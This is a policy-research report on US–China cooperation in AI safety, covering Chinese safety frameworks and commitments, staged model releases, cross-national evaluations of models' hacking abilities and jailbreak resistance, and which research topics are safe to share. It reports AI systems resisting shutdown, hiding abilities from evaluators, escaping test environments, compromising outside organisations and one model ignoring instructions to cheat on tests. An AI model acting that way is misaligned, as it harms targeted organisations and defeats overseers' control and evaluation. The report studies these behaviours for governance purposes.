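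There is less public evidence of consultation. Tse and colleagues thank Stephen Casper of MIT for comments on the open-weight framework and cite at least six works he wrote or co-wrote. They also held a workshop on open-weight models with FAR.AI, an American research group, in Shanghai in July 2026. According to its *Special Edition* on the 2025 World AI Conference, Concordia AI had run a workshop a year earlier on early warning and AI crises with Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, the Carnegie Endowment and two Tsinghua institutes. The participants met under rules that forbid attributing remarks to anyone. The public can therefore see that foreign experts commented, but not which sentence or threshold changed as a result.

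Borrowing is easier to trace because researchers cite what they use. *Towards AI-45° Law* presents the yellow line as complementing and extending policies like Anthropic's. The laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* cites Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's free software for running tests. Tse and colleagues recommend training a copy of a model for biological or cyber misuse, and point to a method that OpenAI researchers published in August 2025.

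Some Western groups make their safety frameworks easy for others to reuse. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a template that any developer can fill in, and it is based mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. METR waived its copyright and links to Chinese-language versions. There is no evidence that a Chinese developer has used the template, and no published framework lists METR or the UK institute as a co-author alongside a Chinese organization.

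SaferAI's *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) came out five months before the Shanghai document and has almost the same name. Both move from identifying risks through analysis and treatment to governance. SaferAI deliberately took this sequence from other industries, where it is standard. The two groups could easily have arrived at it separately, and only parallel drafting is documented.

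A Tsinghua University web page about Zhou's publications claims that "international AI safety institutions" have adopted the report by Chen and colleagues, but does not name the institutions. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues cite the Shanghai framework as one of several independent proposals, which does not amount to adopting it.

### What the companies promised

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, AI companies from several countries made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each signatory promised to set thresholds for severe risks, explain how it would stay below them, and not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The companies were to publish their safety frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025. The British government's list of signatories includes three Chinese companies: Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI. The United States put Zhipu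 on the Entity List in January 2025.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that had published a framework by late 2025. Most are American, and the others include Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found many of the twelve frameworks weak. None of the twelve developers is Chinese, and the three Chinese signatories still had not published a framework nine months or more after the deadline.

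Z.ai's work with Concordia AI brings it closer to what it promised in Seoul. The open-weight framework contains thresholds, tests and responses, and three Z.ai employees helped write it. But it addresses developers in general, and Z.ai does not commit in the text to following it. A short statement that the company will apply the framework to its next model would bring it much closer.

Seventeen Chinese companies made their own safety commitments in December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be transparent about their models, and support research on frontier safety. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, manages the scheme with an industry alliance. In July 2025 CnAISDA released a revised version that added promises to assess misuse in "high-risk scenarios" and take part in international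 exchanges on managing risk.

By then the scheme had 22 signatories. The five new ones were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms company ZTE. Few of them build leading AI models, so the longer list provides little evidence of how leading developers behave. CAICT also published 43 examples of how signatories were keeping their promises, but Concordia AI found them too general to show what any one company did.

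The Chinese commitments cover similar subjects to the Seoul commitments but lack their central feature. They do not define severe risks or set a threshold at which a company must stop. Foreign engagement probably influenced the idea of making commitments, and it certainly shaped the new promise about international exchanges. Domestic institutions best explain the form of the commitments, since a ministry's think tank ran the scheme and an officially backed association released the revision. Companies also had a commercial reason to join, because signing required little of them and kept them on good terms with a body that tests their products.

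In February 2026 CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Chinese developers that want a good result from this state-backed tester now have a domestic reason to work on the same risks that foreign scientists raise.

### TC260's framework

The standards committee TC260 has issued an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. It differs from a developer's framework. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version as a "toolbox" that catalogued risks and countermeasures in preparation for more detailed rules.

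The framework's scope has grown each year. The first version covered flaws in AI systems and risks in their use, and the second added wider effects on jobs and ethics. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes growing concern in 2025 about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control. Version 3.0, from 14 September 2026, focuses on AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user instead of only answering questions.

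Some passages of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) closely resemble the work of Western safety institutes. The committee describes models that refuse to shut down, hide their abilities from evaluators, or break out of a test environment into real outside systems to get a better score. It warns that AI has begun to improve itself in ways that people may fail to predict or control, and calls for research towards agreed rules on catastrophic risks. This is a considerable change from two years earlier, when the committee dropped deception by AI from a draft national standard.

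Other passages reflect different priorities. The committee calls innovation the "first priority". It lists false statements, bias and illegal content alongside catastrophic dangers, and grades risks by the setting, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of use. It criticises open-weight models because users can remove their safeguards, and closed models because outsiders cannot audit them. It counts export controls as a supply-chain risk, saying that "individual countries" use them to cut off chips, software and tools. American and Chinese officials could therefore agree on the passages about deception but disagree over whether Washington's chip rules are a safety problem.

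The framework is not law. In an interview for *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a programme from the state broadcaster CCTV's news service (央视新闻), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng called it a ruler against which regulators can measure companies, and said companies that follow it may win more trust from customers. These incentives give it more force in China than the word "voluntary" suggests, though a regulator would find it hard to enforce a general warning about loss of control.

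Domestic politics best explains the text and timing of the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0. The release notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names only Chinese drafting bodies, which worked under the guidance of the national internet regulator. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, Xi gave the keynote at the World AI Conference two months before the release, and the same regulator and the economic planning agency issued a new AI initiative there.

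Foreign engagement may have had an influence earlier. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that prominent Chinese scientists helped make AI safety a respectable policy subject in China, though one ranked below economic growth, by taking part in the Bletchley summit and signing an international statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Evidence from abroad probably had an influence too. The passage about models breaking into outside systems may refer to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July, although the committee names no company. Such an incident can influence Chinese officials even if nobody has discussed it with them at a conference.

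TC260 published the full text in Chinese and English, evidently with foreign readers in mind. European standards bodies had followed the series from the start. SESEC, a European project that sends a standards expert to China, reported on the first version in English in *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). Foreign specialists can therefore compare the versions line by line, but there is no sign that they helped write them.

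### Changes in how Chinese developers release models

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced that its new model GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would use the time to test and strengthen its safeguards. Z.ai let selected security partners examine the model first, then gave other users access, including through an API, and released the weights last.

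OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register for access to their most capable hacking models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that Z.ai's restriction was temporary. The two-week restriction gives defenders some time to repair the flaws that the model finds, but afterwards an attacker can download the model and remove any safeguards Z.ai has added.

Still, a leading Chinese developer changed how it released a model and gave a safety reason for doing so. That is the third step of the yardstick, a change in what an institution does, and better evidence than the founding of CnAISDA because it concerns an actual model. It is harder to show that foreign engagement caused the change. Z.ai had signed the Seoul commitments, Concordia AI had held its workshop with FAR.AI only weeks before the release, and staged release was a familiar idea among Western researchers. But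 Z.ai's joint framework with Concordia AI came out three months after the release and cites it as an example, so the published framework cannot have caused the change.

No Chinese rule is known to have required the delay, and TC260's version 3.0 was still a month away. Commercial motives are plausible. Z.ai published the model's scores on two hacking tests, which advertised its strength, and customers had to go through the company to use the model before the weights came out. The best explanation may be that Z.ai adopted a shorter version of what its American competitors were doing, for both safety and reputation.

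In late October, Concordia AI reported that Moonshot, another Beijing developer, had curbed the cyberattack abilities of its Kimi models that autumn.

A Chinese developer can learn at least one way to weaken a model's hacking skills without talking to anyone abroad, because Anthropic and other Western groups published research in 2025 on filtering dangerous material out of training data. TC260 warned about the spread of hacking skills in September, so Moonshot may have been responding to domestic pressure, though it may have made its decision before then. Weaker hacking skills could be a commercial disadvantage in a market where developers compete on benchmarks, but they may reassure business customers.

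The cases of Z.ai and Moonshot weaken the argument that dialogue was necessary for companies to act. Z.ai had signed an international commitment and worked closely with Concordia AI. Moonshot was not on the British list of Seoul signatories, and none of its staff contributed to either Singapore Consensus. Yet between August and October, both companies took steps against the misuse of their models for hacking. Concordia AI also reported in October that ByteDance had set up a new safety department. Axios noted that Chinese open-weight models were catching up with American ones at finding and exploiting security flaws, which gave both Z.ai and Moonshot a reason to act. Contact with foreign experts may have influenced which measures each company chose, but neither has published an account that would show whether it did.

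## Safety tests of each other's models

American and Chinese evaluators have tested each other's models without needing an agreement between their governments. Moonshot's Kimi models are open-weight, so anyone with enough computing power can download one and give it hacking tasks. A foreign evaluator who doubts that Moonshot has weakened its models' hacking skills can therefore check without asking the company. Outsiders can also test many closed models, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, by paying for API access.

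### What outsiders can reach

Such tests cover only what a developer has released. They miss the stronger models that companies keep for internal use and any safeguards still in development. Outsiders also rarely see the training data, so they often can't tell whether a model worked out an answer or reproduced it from that data.

Some Western developers give evaluators earlier access. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists a pre-release test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a review of Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated research. No Chinese developer is known to have given a Western evaluator comparable access.

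Test results can also depend on how testers access a model. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the American testers ran a downloaded copy on their own servers rather than using Z.ai's API. They warned that tests through the API might produce different results, especially for safeguards, because a company can add these around a model as well as build them into it. Testing a downloaded copy shows what an attacker could get by running the model privately, which may differ from what an ordinary customer gets through the API.

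Governments can cut off paid access to models. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used its export control powers to order Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the news digest X-Risk Daily (2026). While such an order is in force, Chinese evaluators have to test weaker American models instead. China's draft export controls do not restrict API access.

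### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models in September 2025, comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their work. When testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for bypassing a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

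CAISI also compared prices, counted downloads and measured how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. That December it repeated the last measurement on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and reported that the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. The American tests thus covered propaganda and market share as well as severe risks, much as some Chinese tests covered censorship as well as severe risks.

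For its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, CAISI (2026) combined nine benchmarks into one score with a method from educational testing. The method gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and finds the values that best fit the results:

probability that model *i* solves task *j* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI then rescales ability so that each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by about ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI also expressed the gap in months by matching V4 Pro to an American model that performed at the same level, GPT-5, which was about eight months older.

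The combined score does not show differences that matter for safety. On one mathematics benchmark, V4 Pro solved 97% of the problems and GPT-5.5 solved all of them, but on a set of hacking challenges V4 Pro solved 32% and GPT-5.5 solved 71%.

CAISI's July 2026 results for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 were more favourable than those in its first report on DeepSeek. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on the model, and it refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, even with a jailbreak. But it answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models. It also refused none of the ten tasks that involved building exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. CAISI left the model's built-in safeguards in place for all these tests, though an attacker could remove them.

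Later that month, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) joined CAISI to test Moonshot's Kimi K3, a few days before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, so the results show a danger to small, badly protected companies more than to banks.

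### Chinese tests of Western models

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, for risks of hacking, biological and chemical misuse, and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* summarises the first report, for the third quarter of 2025. On one test of safeguards, only 40% of the models scored above 80, and 20% scored below 60. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models were the only families that scored above 80 on every safeguard test. Results for honesty were worse, with four models scoring above 80 and 30% scoring below 50.

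Concordia AI is based in Beijing and had no obvious reason to flatter American companies, but it found that the leading American models were harder to misuse, as CAISI had found when it tested DeepSeek. The two organisations tested different sets of models in different ways, so they agree on the direction of the gap but not on its size.

By May 2026, Concordia AI's report for the first quarter had found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated, according to its *AI Safety in China*. The organisation launched version 2.0 of the platform in Shanghai on 19 July, and its August update announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Part of the rise may come from the new version if it uses harder tasks or a different scale. Comparing the same models' scores on both versions would show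 how much.

The Shanghai AI Lab has also tested Chinese and Western models together, using the green, yellow and red zones of its framework. In the first round, in July 2025, no model crossed the yellow line for AI research outside human control or for hacking, though the hacking result is now badly out of date. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and Chen, Lu and colleagues could not rule out that most also belonged there for biological and chemical weapons.

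### Do the testers agree?

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 offers the best check, because at least four outside organisations tested it within three months of its release in August 2026. Three sets of testers used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model tries to write the most powerful exploit it can for each flaw, and a program runs the code and awards up to 16 points. An exploit that earns all 16 can make the target run any code the attacker chooses.

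The scores below are percentages of the maximum. They come from CAISI and from *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news report on tests by Japan's AI safety institute.

| Model | Japan's institute | CAISI | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21% | 21% | Not reported |
| GLM-5.3 | 52% | about 61% | about 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33% | 38% | Not applicable |

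The agreement on GLM-5.2 is close, though CAISI and its British partner later scored that model at 24%. The differences over GLM-5.3 are hard to interpret because the testers counted attempts differently. CAISI tried each task three times and kept the best result, while the Japanese institute normally tried once. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), combines everything the model achieved on a task across three "revisions". All three testers still found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good at this work as CAISI and the Japanese institute had found GLM-5.2.

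The Japanese institute almost reached the opposite conclusion, because in its first run GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 points out of 16, well below GLM-5.2. The testers found in the logs that the model had never submitted code for scoring on 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings at once that controlled how the software handled the model's reasoning, including whether it passed earlier reasoning back to the model. The score rose to 8.34, but the testers can't say which change mattered most.

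Testers who agree with each other can still all be wrong. Irregular, a security company, planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that code the model remembered from training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs the testers examined. The model repeatedly reproduced remembered code even when the testers forbade it. ExploitBench uses published flaws, so memory may have raised the scores that every tester measured. But the exploits did run, and an attacker could use them whether the model had invented or remembered them.

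Memory has less to do with whether a model refuses. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 refused none of 13 simulated attacks and completed three of them at least once. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic bypassed the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude models with their safeguards on (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains from that comparison, but Irregular's result is consistent with it, so the weakness is probably real.

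### Competition or a common set of facts

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, presented CAISI's first report as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". His department takes the same view in its mandate for CAISI, which NIST now calls the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The centre is to assess "adversary" systems, look for back doors in them and track international competition. In August 2026 the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) cited the Kimi K3 results in a letter to the Commerce Department, arguing that CAISI could not be without a leader at such a critical moment in Chinese AI development.

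A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that these tests are part of the contest, because the tester picks the tasks and announces the result without giving the developer a chance to object first. Developers also pick tasks that favour their models. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about level with American models that were only two months old.

The tests are still useful despite that disagreement, because CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. The two sides therefore differed mainly over which tasks to count. CAISI also published findings that did not suit Lutnick's message. For example, V4 Pro cost less to run than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, and GLM-5.2 withstood the public hijacking attacks.

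Such facts could help the two governments even if they never test anything together. If a criminal gang used GLM-5.3 to break into an American hospital's computers, officials on both sides would already know from Z.ai's own figures that the model could write working exploits, and they could use their first call to discuss who was responsible.

This defence is strongest for public benchmarks and open-weight models, where the other side can repeat the work. CAISI keeps its test of resistance to hijacking and its biology questions private so that the answers stay out of training data, but this also prevents Z.ai from checking the score. Nothing published so far shows that a Chinese developer fixed a weakness because CAISI had pointed it out.

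### Testing together

In a joint test, both sides agree on the tasks and settings beforehand and see each other's results before anyone announces them. The Kimi K3 evaluation was joint in this sense only between Britain and the United States. The published assessment describes no role in the test for Moonshot, the model's developer.

Chinese and Western specialists began discussing joint testing before they publicly tested each other's models. At a forum in Shanghai in July 2024, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum called for a shared vocabulary, so that everyone would use terms such as "red-teaming", the deliberate search for a model's weaknesses, in the same way. Qiao Yu of the Shanghai AI Lab also called for international cooperation (Concordia AI, 2024).

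On 3 December 2024, Concordia AI and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, which develops open-source testing tools, held a closed workshop in Singapore for more than 20 researchers and other professionals from over six countries. The participants compared how different jurisdictions test models, then discussed how to identify, measure, reduce and monitor risks. According to Concordia AI's readout, some proposed shared testing environments and coordinated red-teaming exercises. The group thought formal standards might be premature, but saw particular promise in open sets of tests that several countries would develop together.

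Two years later, there is no public sign that a Western and a Chinese institution have built such a set or run such an exercise. The closest example is Singapore's work with the Beijing Academy on finding weaknesses in models, and Singapore is the neutral host in most of these cases. The Singapore Consensus text that Singapore AISI published in July 2026 includes principles for validating a system before deployment and for making it resistant to attack. Meserole, Brian Tse of Concordia AI and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University sat on its steering committee. They agreed on what good testing involves, but nobody has yet used the text to test a model across the US–China divide.

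### What an exchange between governments would need

Bessent said in November that the two governments would compare their testing methods. They would have to start with tasks that measure the same thing. CAISI's biology test records whether a model answers a sensitive question and in how much detail, but not whether the answer is right. The Shanghai AI Lab's question sets measure what the model knows. A model that confidently gives wrong instructions for growing a virus would do badly on CAISI's test but look harmless on the Shanghai one.

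The Japanese institute found that test settings matter as much as the tasks. In a sensible first exercise, each side would run the same public benchmark on two open-weight models, one American and one Chinese. The two sides would fix the number of attempts and the computing budget in advance, then exchange logs as well as scores. Neither country would have to reveal an unreleased model, and a failure like the one in Tokyo would show up within days.

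Finding counterparts who trust each other will be harder. CAISI is supposed to coordinate with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, so Chinese officials may suspect that any weakness they report to it will reach people who could exploit it. China has several possible counterparts, including CAICT, the Shanghai AI Lab and CnAISDA, and Beijing would have to say which of them can share results. Singapore could run the tests if neither government accepted the other's laboratory.

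Both sides would also have to withhold some details, because a successful run on ExploitBench produces a working exploit, and a good set of biology questions can show an attacker what to look up. The governments could exchange definitions, scoring rules and overall results but keep their exploits and most sensitive questions secret. That would limit how far either government could check the other's work on the worst risks.

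Some of this exchange can happen in public. NIST has invited comments until 22 February 2027 on draft practices for measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives someone who wants to do harm. Chinese evaluators can read the draft and try the practices on their own models without a licence.

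## Which topics can be shared safely: joint papers, policy documents and an expert poll

A good test of a dangerous ability can help someone build that ability, and other safety research carries a similar risk. An American institute that helps a Chinese laboratory make its models safer may also help make them more capable, which Washington wants the chip controls to prevent. Whether this risk justifies refusing to cooperate depends on the topic.

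### When safety work makes models stronger

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives reinforcement learning from human feedback as one example of the worry. In this method, a developer trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. The method works whatever the raters believe, so a developer can use it to instil Communist Party ideology as easily as respect for freedom.

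Interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model, has in a few cases given developers ideas for more efficient designs. These designs are no safer, but they need less computing power, so they are especially useful to developers who can't buy enough advanced chips. The export controls therefore make this research more valuable to China and riskier for Washington to share.

Better safety can also encourage a rival to take more risks. In the 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised people from detonating a nuclear weapon. It later refused to share the technology with Pakistan because American officials feared that Pakistan would then keep its weapons closer to launch. Similarly, if AI became somewhat more reliable, China's armed forces might put it in charge of tasks for which it was still too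 unreliable.

RAND accepts that Chinese researchers will discover most of these methods anyway, but thinks that a lead of even a few months could matter if AI progress speeds up. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment wrote in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, considered the Shanghai AI Lab's results on extreme risks similar to his own company's. Such a laboratory would probably learn little about building stronger models from a general discussion of test methods, though the details of a particular test might still be worth protecting.

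The danger of sharing AI safety work varies by topic, though specialists disagree about where to draw the line. RAND would mostly avoid technical work and discuss risk management, red lines and incident reporting. It also thinks the United States could learn from China about incident reporting, which all three of China's AI regulations at the time required in some form. *Topics for Track IIs*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's (IAPS) list of subjects for unofficial dialogues, includes technical methods that do little to make models more capable, such as ways to detect dangerous behavior and to keep several AI systems safe when they interact. IAPS would also share technical details of tests for abilities that could help a misaligned model escape oversight.

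### How much researchers already publish together

American and Chinese researchers wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in a decade, more than researchers from any other two countries, according to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025), which used figures from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, used the same observatory's data to look at safety research alone. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the most frequent foreign partner of American researchers, and it kept that position, though most American safety papers had no foreign co-author. The paper leaves out the incomplete data for 2023 and 2024, so its series ends in 2022, the year of the first chip rule, and cannot show whether the controls reduced joint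 work on safety.

The newer counts are harder to compare. Will Knight of WIRED analysed papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, with the help of an OpenAI coding tool. Ben's Bites' *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS* reports his results: 141 papers (2.7%) involved US–Chinese collaboration in 2025, compared with 134 of 4,497 (3.0%) the year before. Collaboration had not collapsed, but these figures cover all AI research, not just safety.

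In research on bias in AI, China was only the fourth most frequent partner of the United States. *Whose fairness?* (2026) counted 13 joint papers with China, 14 with Germany, 17 with Canada and 29 with Britain. Bias is only one part of safety research, and a few more joint papers would have raised China's rank.

Co-authorship figures also exaggerate how closely people work together. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Cross-Border Tech Research Metrics* explains that a paper by authors in New York, Oxford and Beijing counts once for each pair of countries. A long international report therefore adds to the US–China total even if its American and Chinese authors never exchanged a draft.

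Chinese safety researchers also have more colleagues at home than they used to. Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* counts 6,772 English-language papers from 2019 to 2024 with an author at a Chinese organisation, and 11,829 with an author at an American one. Over that period, output grew by 365% in China and 66% in the United States. Tsinghua ranked fifth and was the only non-American institution among the ten most productive, according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket*. If the share of joint papers falls, one reason may be that both countries, especially China, are producing more papers of their own.

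Politics is a more worrying explanation. In March 2026 the NeurIPS organisers announced that they would not review or publish papers from institutions under US sanctions and trade restrictions, which caused a row among researchers (The Wire China, *The AI Science Separation*, 2026). ASPI, an Australian think tank, analysed more than seven million papers on 74 technologies in *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* and concluded that the two countries' research is drawing apart. AI was an exception in 2021, when the Emerging Technology Observatory found that joint papers had risen by about 3% in a year.

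### Rating the risk of each research area

Bucknall and colleagues also assessed which areas of safety research rivals could work on together. The paper has 22 authors, many of them at Oxford and none at a Chinese institution, so the ratings reflect Western judgement. They considered four ways in which joint work could do harm:

- It could make the most capable AI stronger everywhere.
- It could help a rival catch up or pull ahead.
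- It could reveal secrets about other sensitive technology.
- It could give a partner the chance to do damage, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

They applied these criteria to four areas. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as safety frameworks and rules for reporting incidents. Verification covers ways to check claims, such as a developer's statement of how much computing power it used to train a model. Evaluation means testing models, and infrastructure means the shared software or computers researchers use for safety work.

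| Area | Stronger AI everywhere | Help to a rival | Secrets revealed | Chance to do damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluation | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

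The two governments could write a common standard for reporting AI incidents, for example one requiring a company to tell its government within a day if its model breaks into an outside system. Writing the standard would not make any model more capable, and neither side would have to describe its models or give the other access to them. The main risk is political, because countries sometimes push for standards that favour their own companies. Bucknall and colleagues accuse Chinese participants of having done this in telecoms, but consider such misuse the exception. Using the standard would be riskier than writing it, since a report on a real incident could expose a weakness that nobody had yet fixed.

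A joint test of whether a model could attack an electricity grid would be much harder to share safely. The testers would need good elicitation, meaning ways of drawing out the model's full ability. This can be as simple as telling models to "think step by step", an instruction that greatly improved their results on many tasks and that some developers now build into their products. Sharing such methods would teach each side how to get more out of its own models, and a developer who wanted a better hacking model could use the test to measure progress.

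A realistic test would also require details of how the grid is defended, which neither government would want to hand over. If one side let the other test an unreleased model, the testers might tamper with it, though Bucknall and colleagues think they would probably be caught. Testing for false or biased answers avoids most of these problems, as does sharing general software for running tests, such as the British institute's Inspect.

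Verification research also has a secrecy problem, because an inspector who visits a data centre to count chips may learn how its security works. Bucknall and colleagues point to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly over their territory with certified cameras of an agreed resolution, so each country knew beforehand what the visitors could see. Developers of verification tools could also publish the code and pay outsiders to find hidden back doors.

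No area scored worse than moderate on any criterion, but this may be misleading. The ratings apply to broad areas, so evaluation can get a mild score even if it includes a dangerous project on biological weapons. The group based the ratings on argument and examples and did not measure what past joint projects had leaked. It also did not compare the benefits of cooperation, so a low score means only that a topic is fairly safe to share. The group states that rivals need not avoid evaluation and infrastructure.

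### Common ground in policy documents

A safe topic is of little use if only one side cares about it. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looked for shared concerns in 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including laws, standards, company white papers and the reports that developers publish with new models. The researchers read the documents in their original languages, marked 430 passages and sorted them by the risk or type of rule they discussed. Two of the researchers then separately rated the overlap on each subject as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion.

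On risks, the United States and China overlapped strongly only on transparency to users and reliability. The US agency NIST defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure", and China's industry ministry uses the word in much the same way. The two countries also agreed strongly that AI can improve safety, for example by spotting cyberattacks, and that governments should consult companies and experts.

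The overlap on dangerous capabilities was moderate. Both countries' documents called for standard tests, but of different kinds. The Chinese think tank CAICT tested whether models gave out information about hazardous chemicals, which it grouped with gambling and pornography as illegal content. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI focused on how much a model would help someone make a weapon, compared with what they could already find online. A model that repeated a page from a chemistry textbook might fail the Chinese test without worrying an American evaluator.

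Loss of control appeared in some Chinese documents but far more often in American ones. That finding is out of date because the researchers collected the documents in April 2024, and both CAICT and the standards committee TC260 have since taken up the subject. Developers in both countries have also experienced it directly. According to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, Anthropic found that its models had compromised three organisations in July 2026, and other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, acted outside the intended limits of safety tests.

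The American evidence is even more out of date. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's order, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that some American interests, including standards and national security, persist from one president to the next. They also did not measure how consistently different readers sorted the same passage, so it is hard to know how many of the moderate ratings another team would have reproduced.

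Even an accurate account of shared concerns would not show that either government was willing to act on them. Both say they want international partners in governing AI, but Siddiqui and colleagues found these statements too broad to reveal real agreement. Specific promises can also fail. In 2015 China and the United States agreed not to support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage, but neither trusted the other to judge intent, and the agreement did not last.

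### What former officials think is feasible

Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked 13 people with experience of such talks what might work. He published the results in ChinaTalk in September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in government dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six worked on AI safety or took part in unofficial dialogues.

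In the expert poll, former officials and safety specialists rated twelve topics from 1 to 5 on two measures. Feasibility was the chance that a government dialogue would make meaningful progress, and value was how much cooperation would reduce serious risks from advanced AI. Both groups thought cooperation was valuable, but the former officials gave only nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software a better than even chance of meaningful progress. The safety specialists were more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

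Four topics led when Kimmel combined feasibility and value:

- the risk that current or near-future models will help people use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or explosives
- biosecurity controls on models
- misuse by non-state actors
- nuclear risk

The former officials considered only two topics more likely than not to succeed. These were nuclear risk, which made the combined list, and repairing open-source software, which did not. The other three topics on the list were there because of their perceived value, the specialists' optimism, or both.

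The poll is a useful record of experienced opinion, but it is very small. If one of the seven officials had given a topic 5 instead of 1, the group's average would have risen by almost 0.6 points. Kimmel found the participants through his own contacts and their referrals, and the government group included no Chinese officials. Former officials may also be too pessimistic because they remember failed talks, while people who run unofficial dialogues have reasons to believe in their value.

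The officials' pessimism has some basis. Kimmel recalls that during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis hotline, and the Chinese military did not connect the call.

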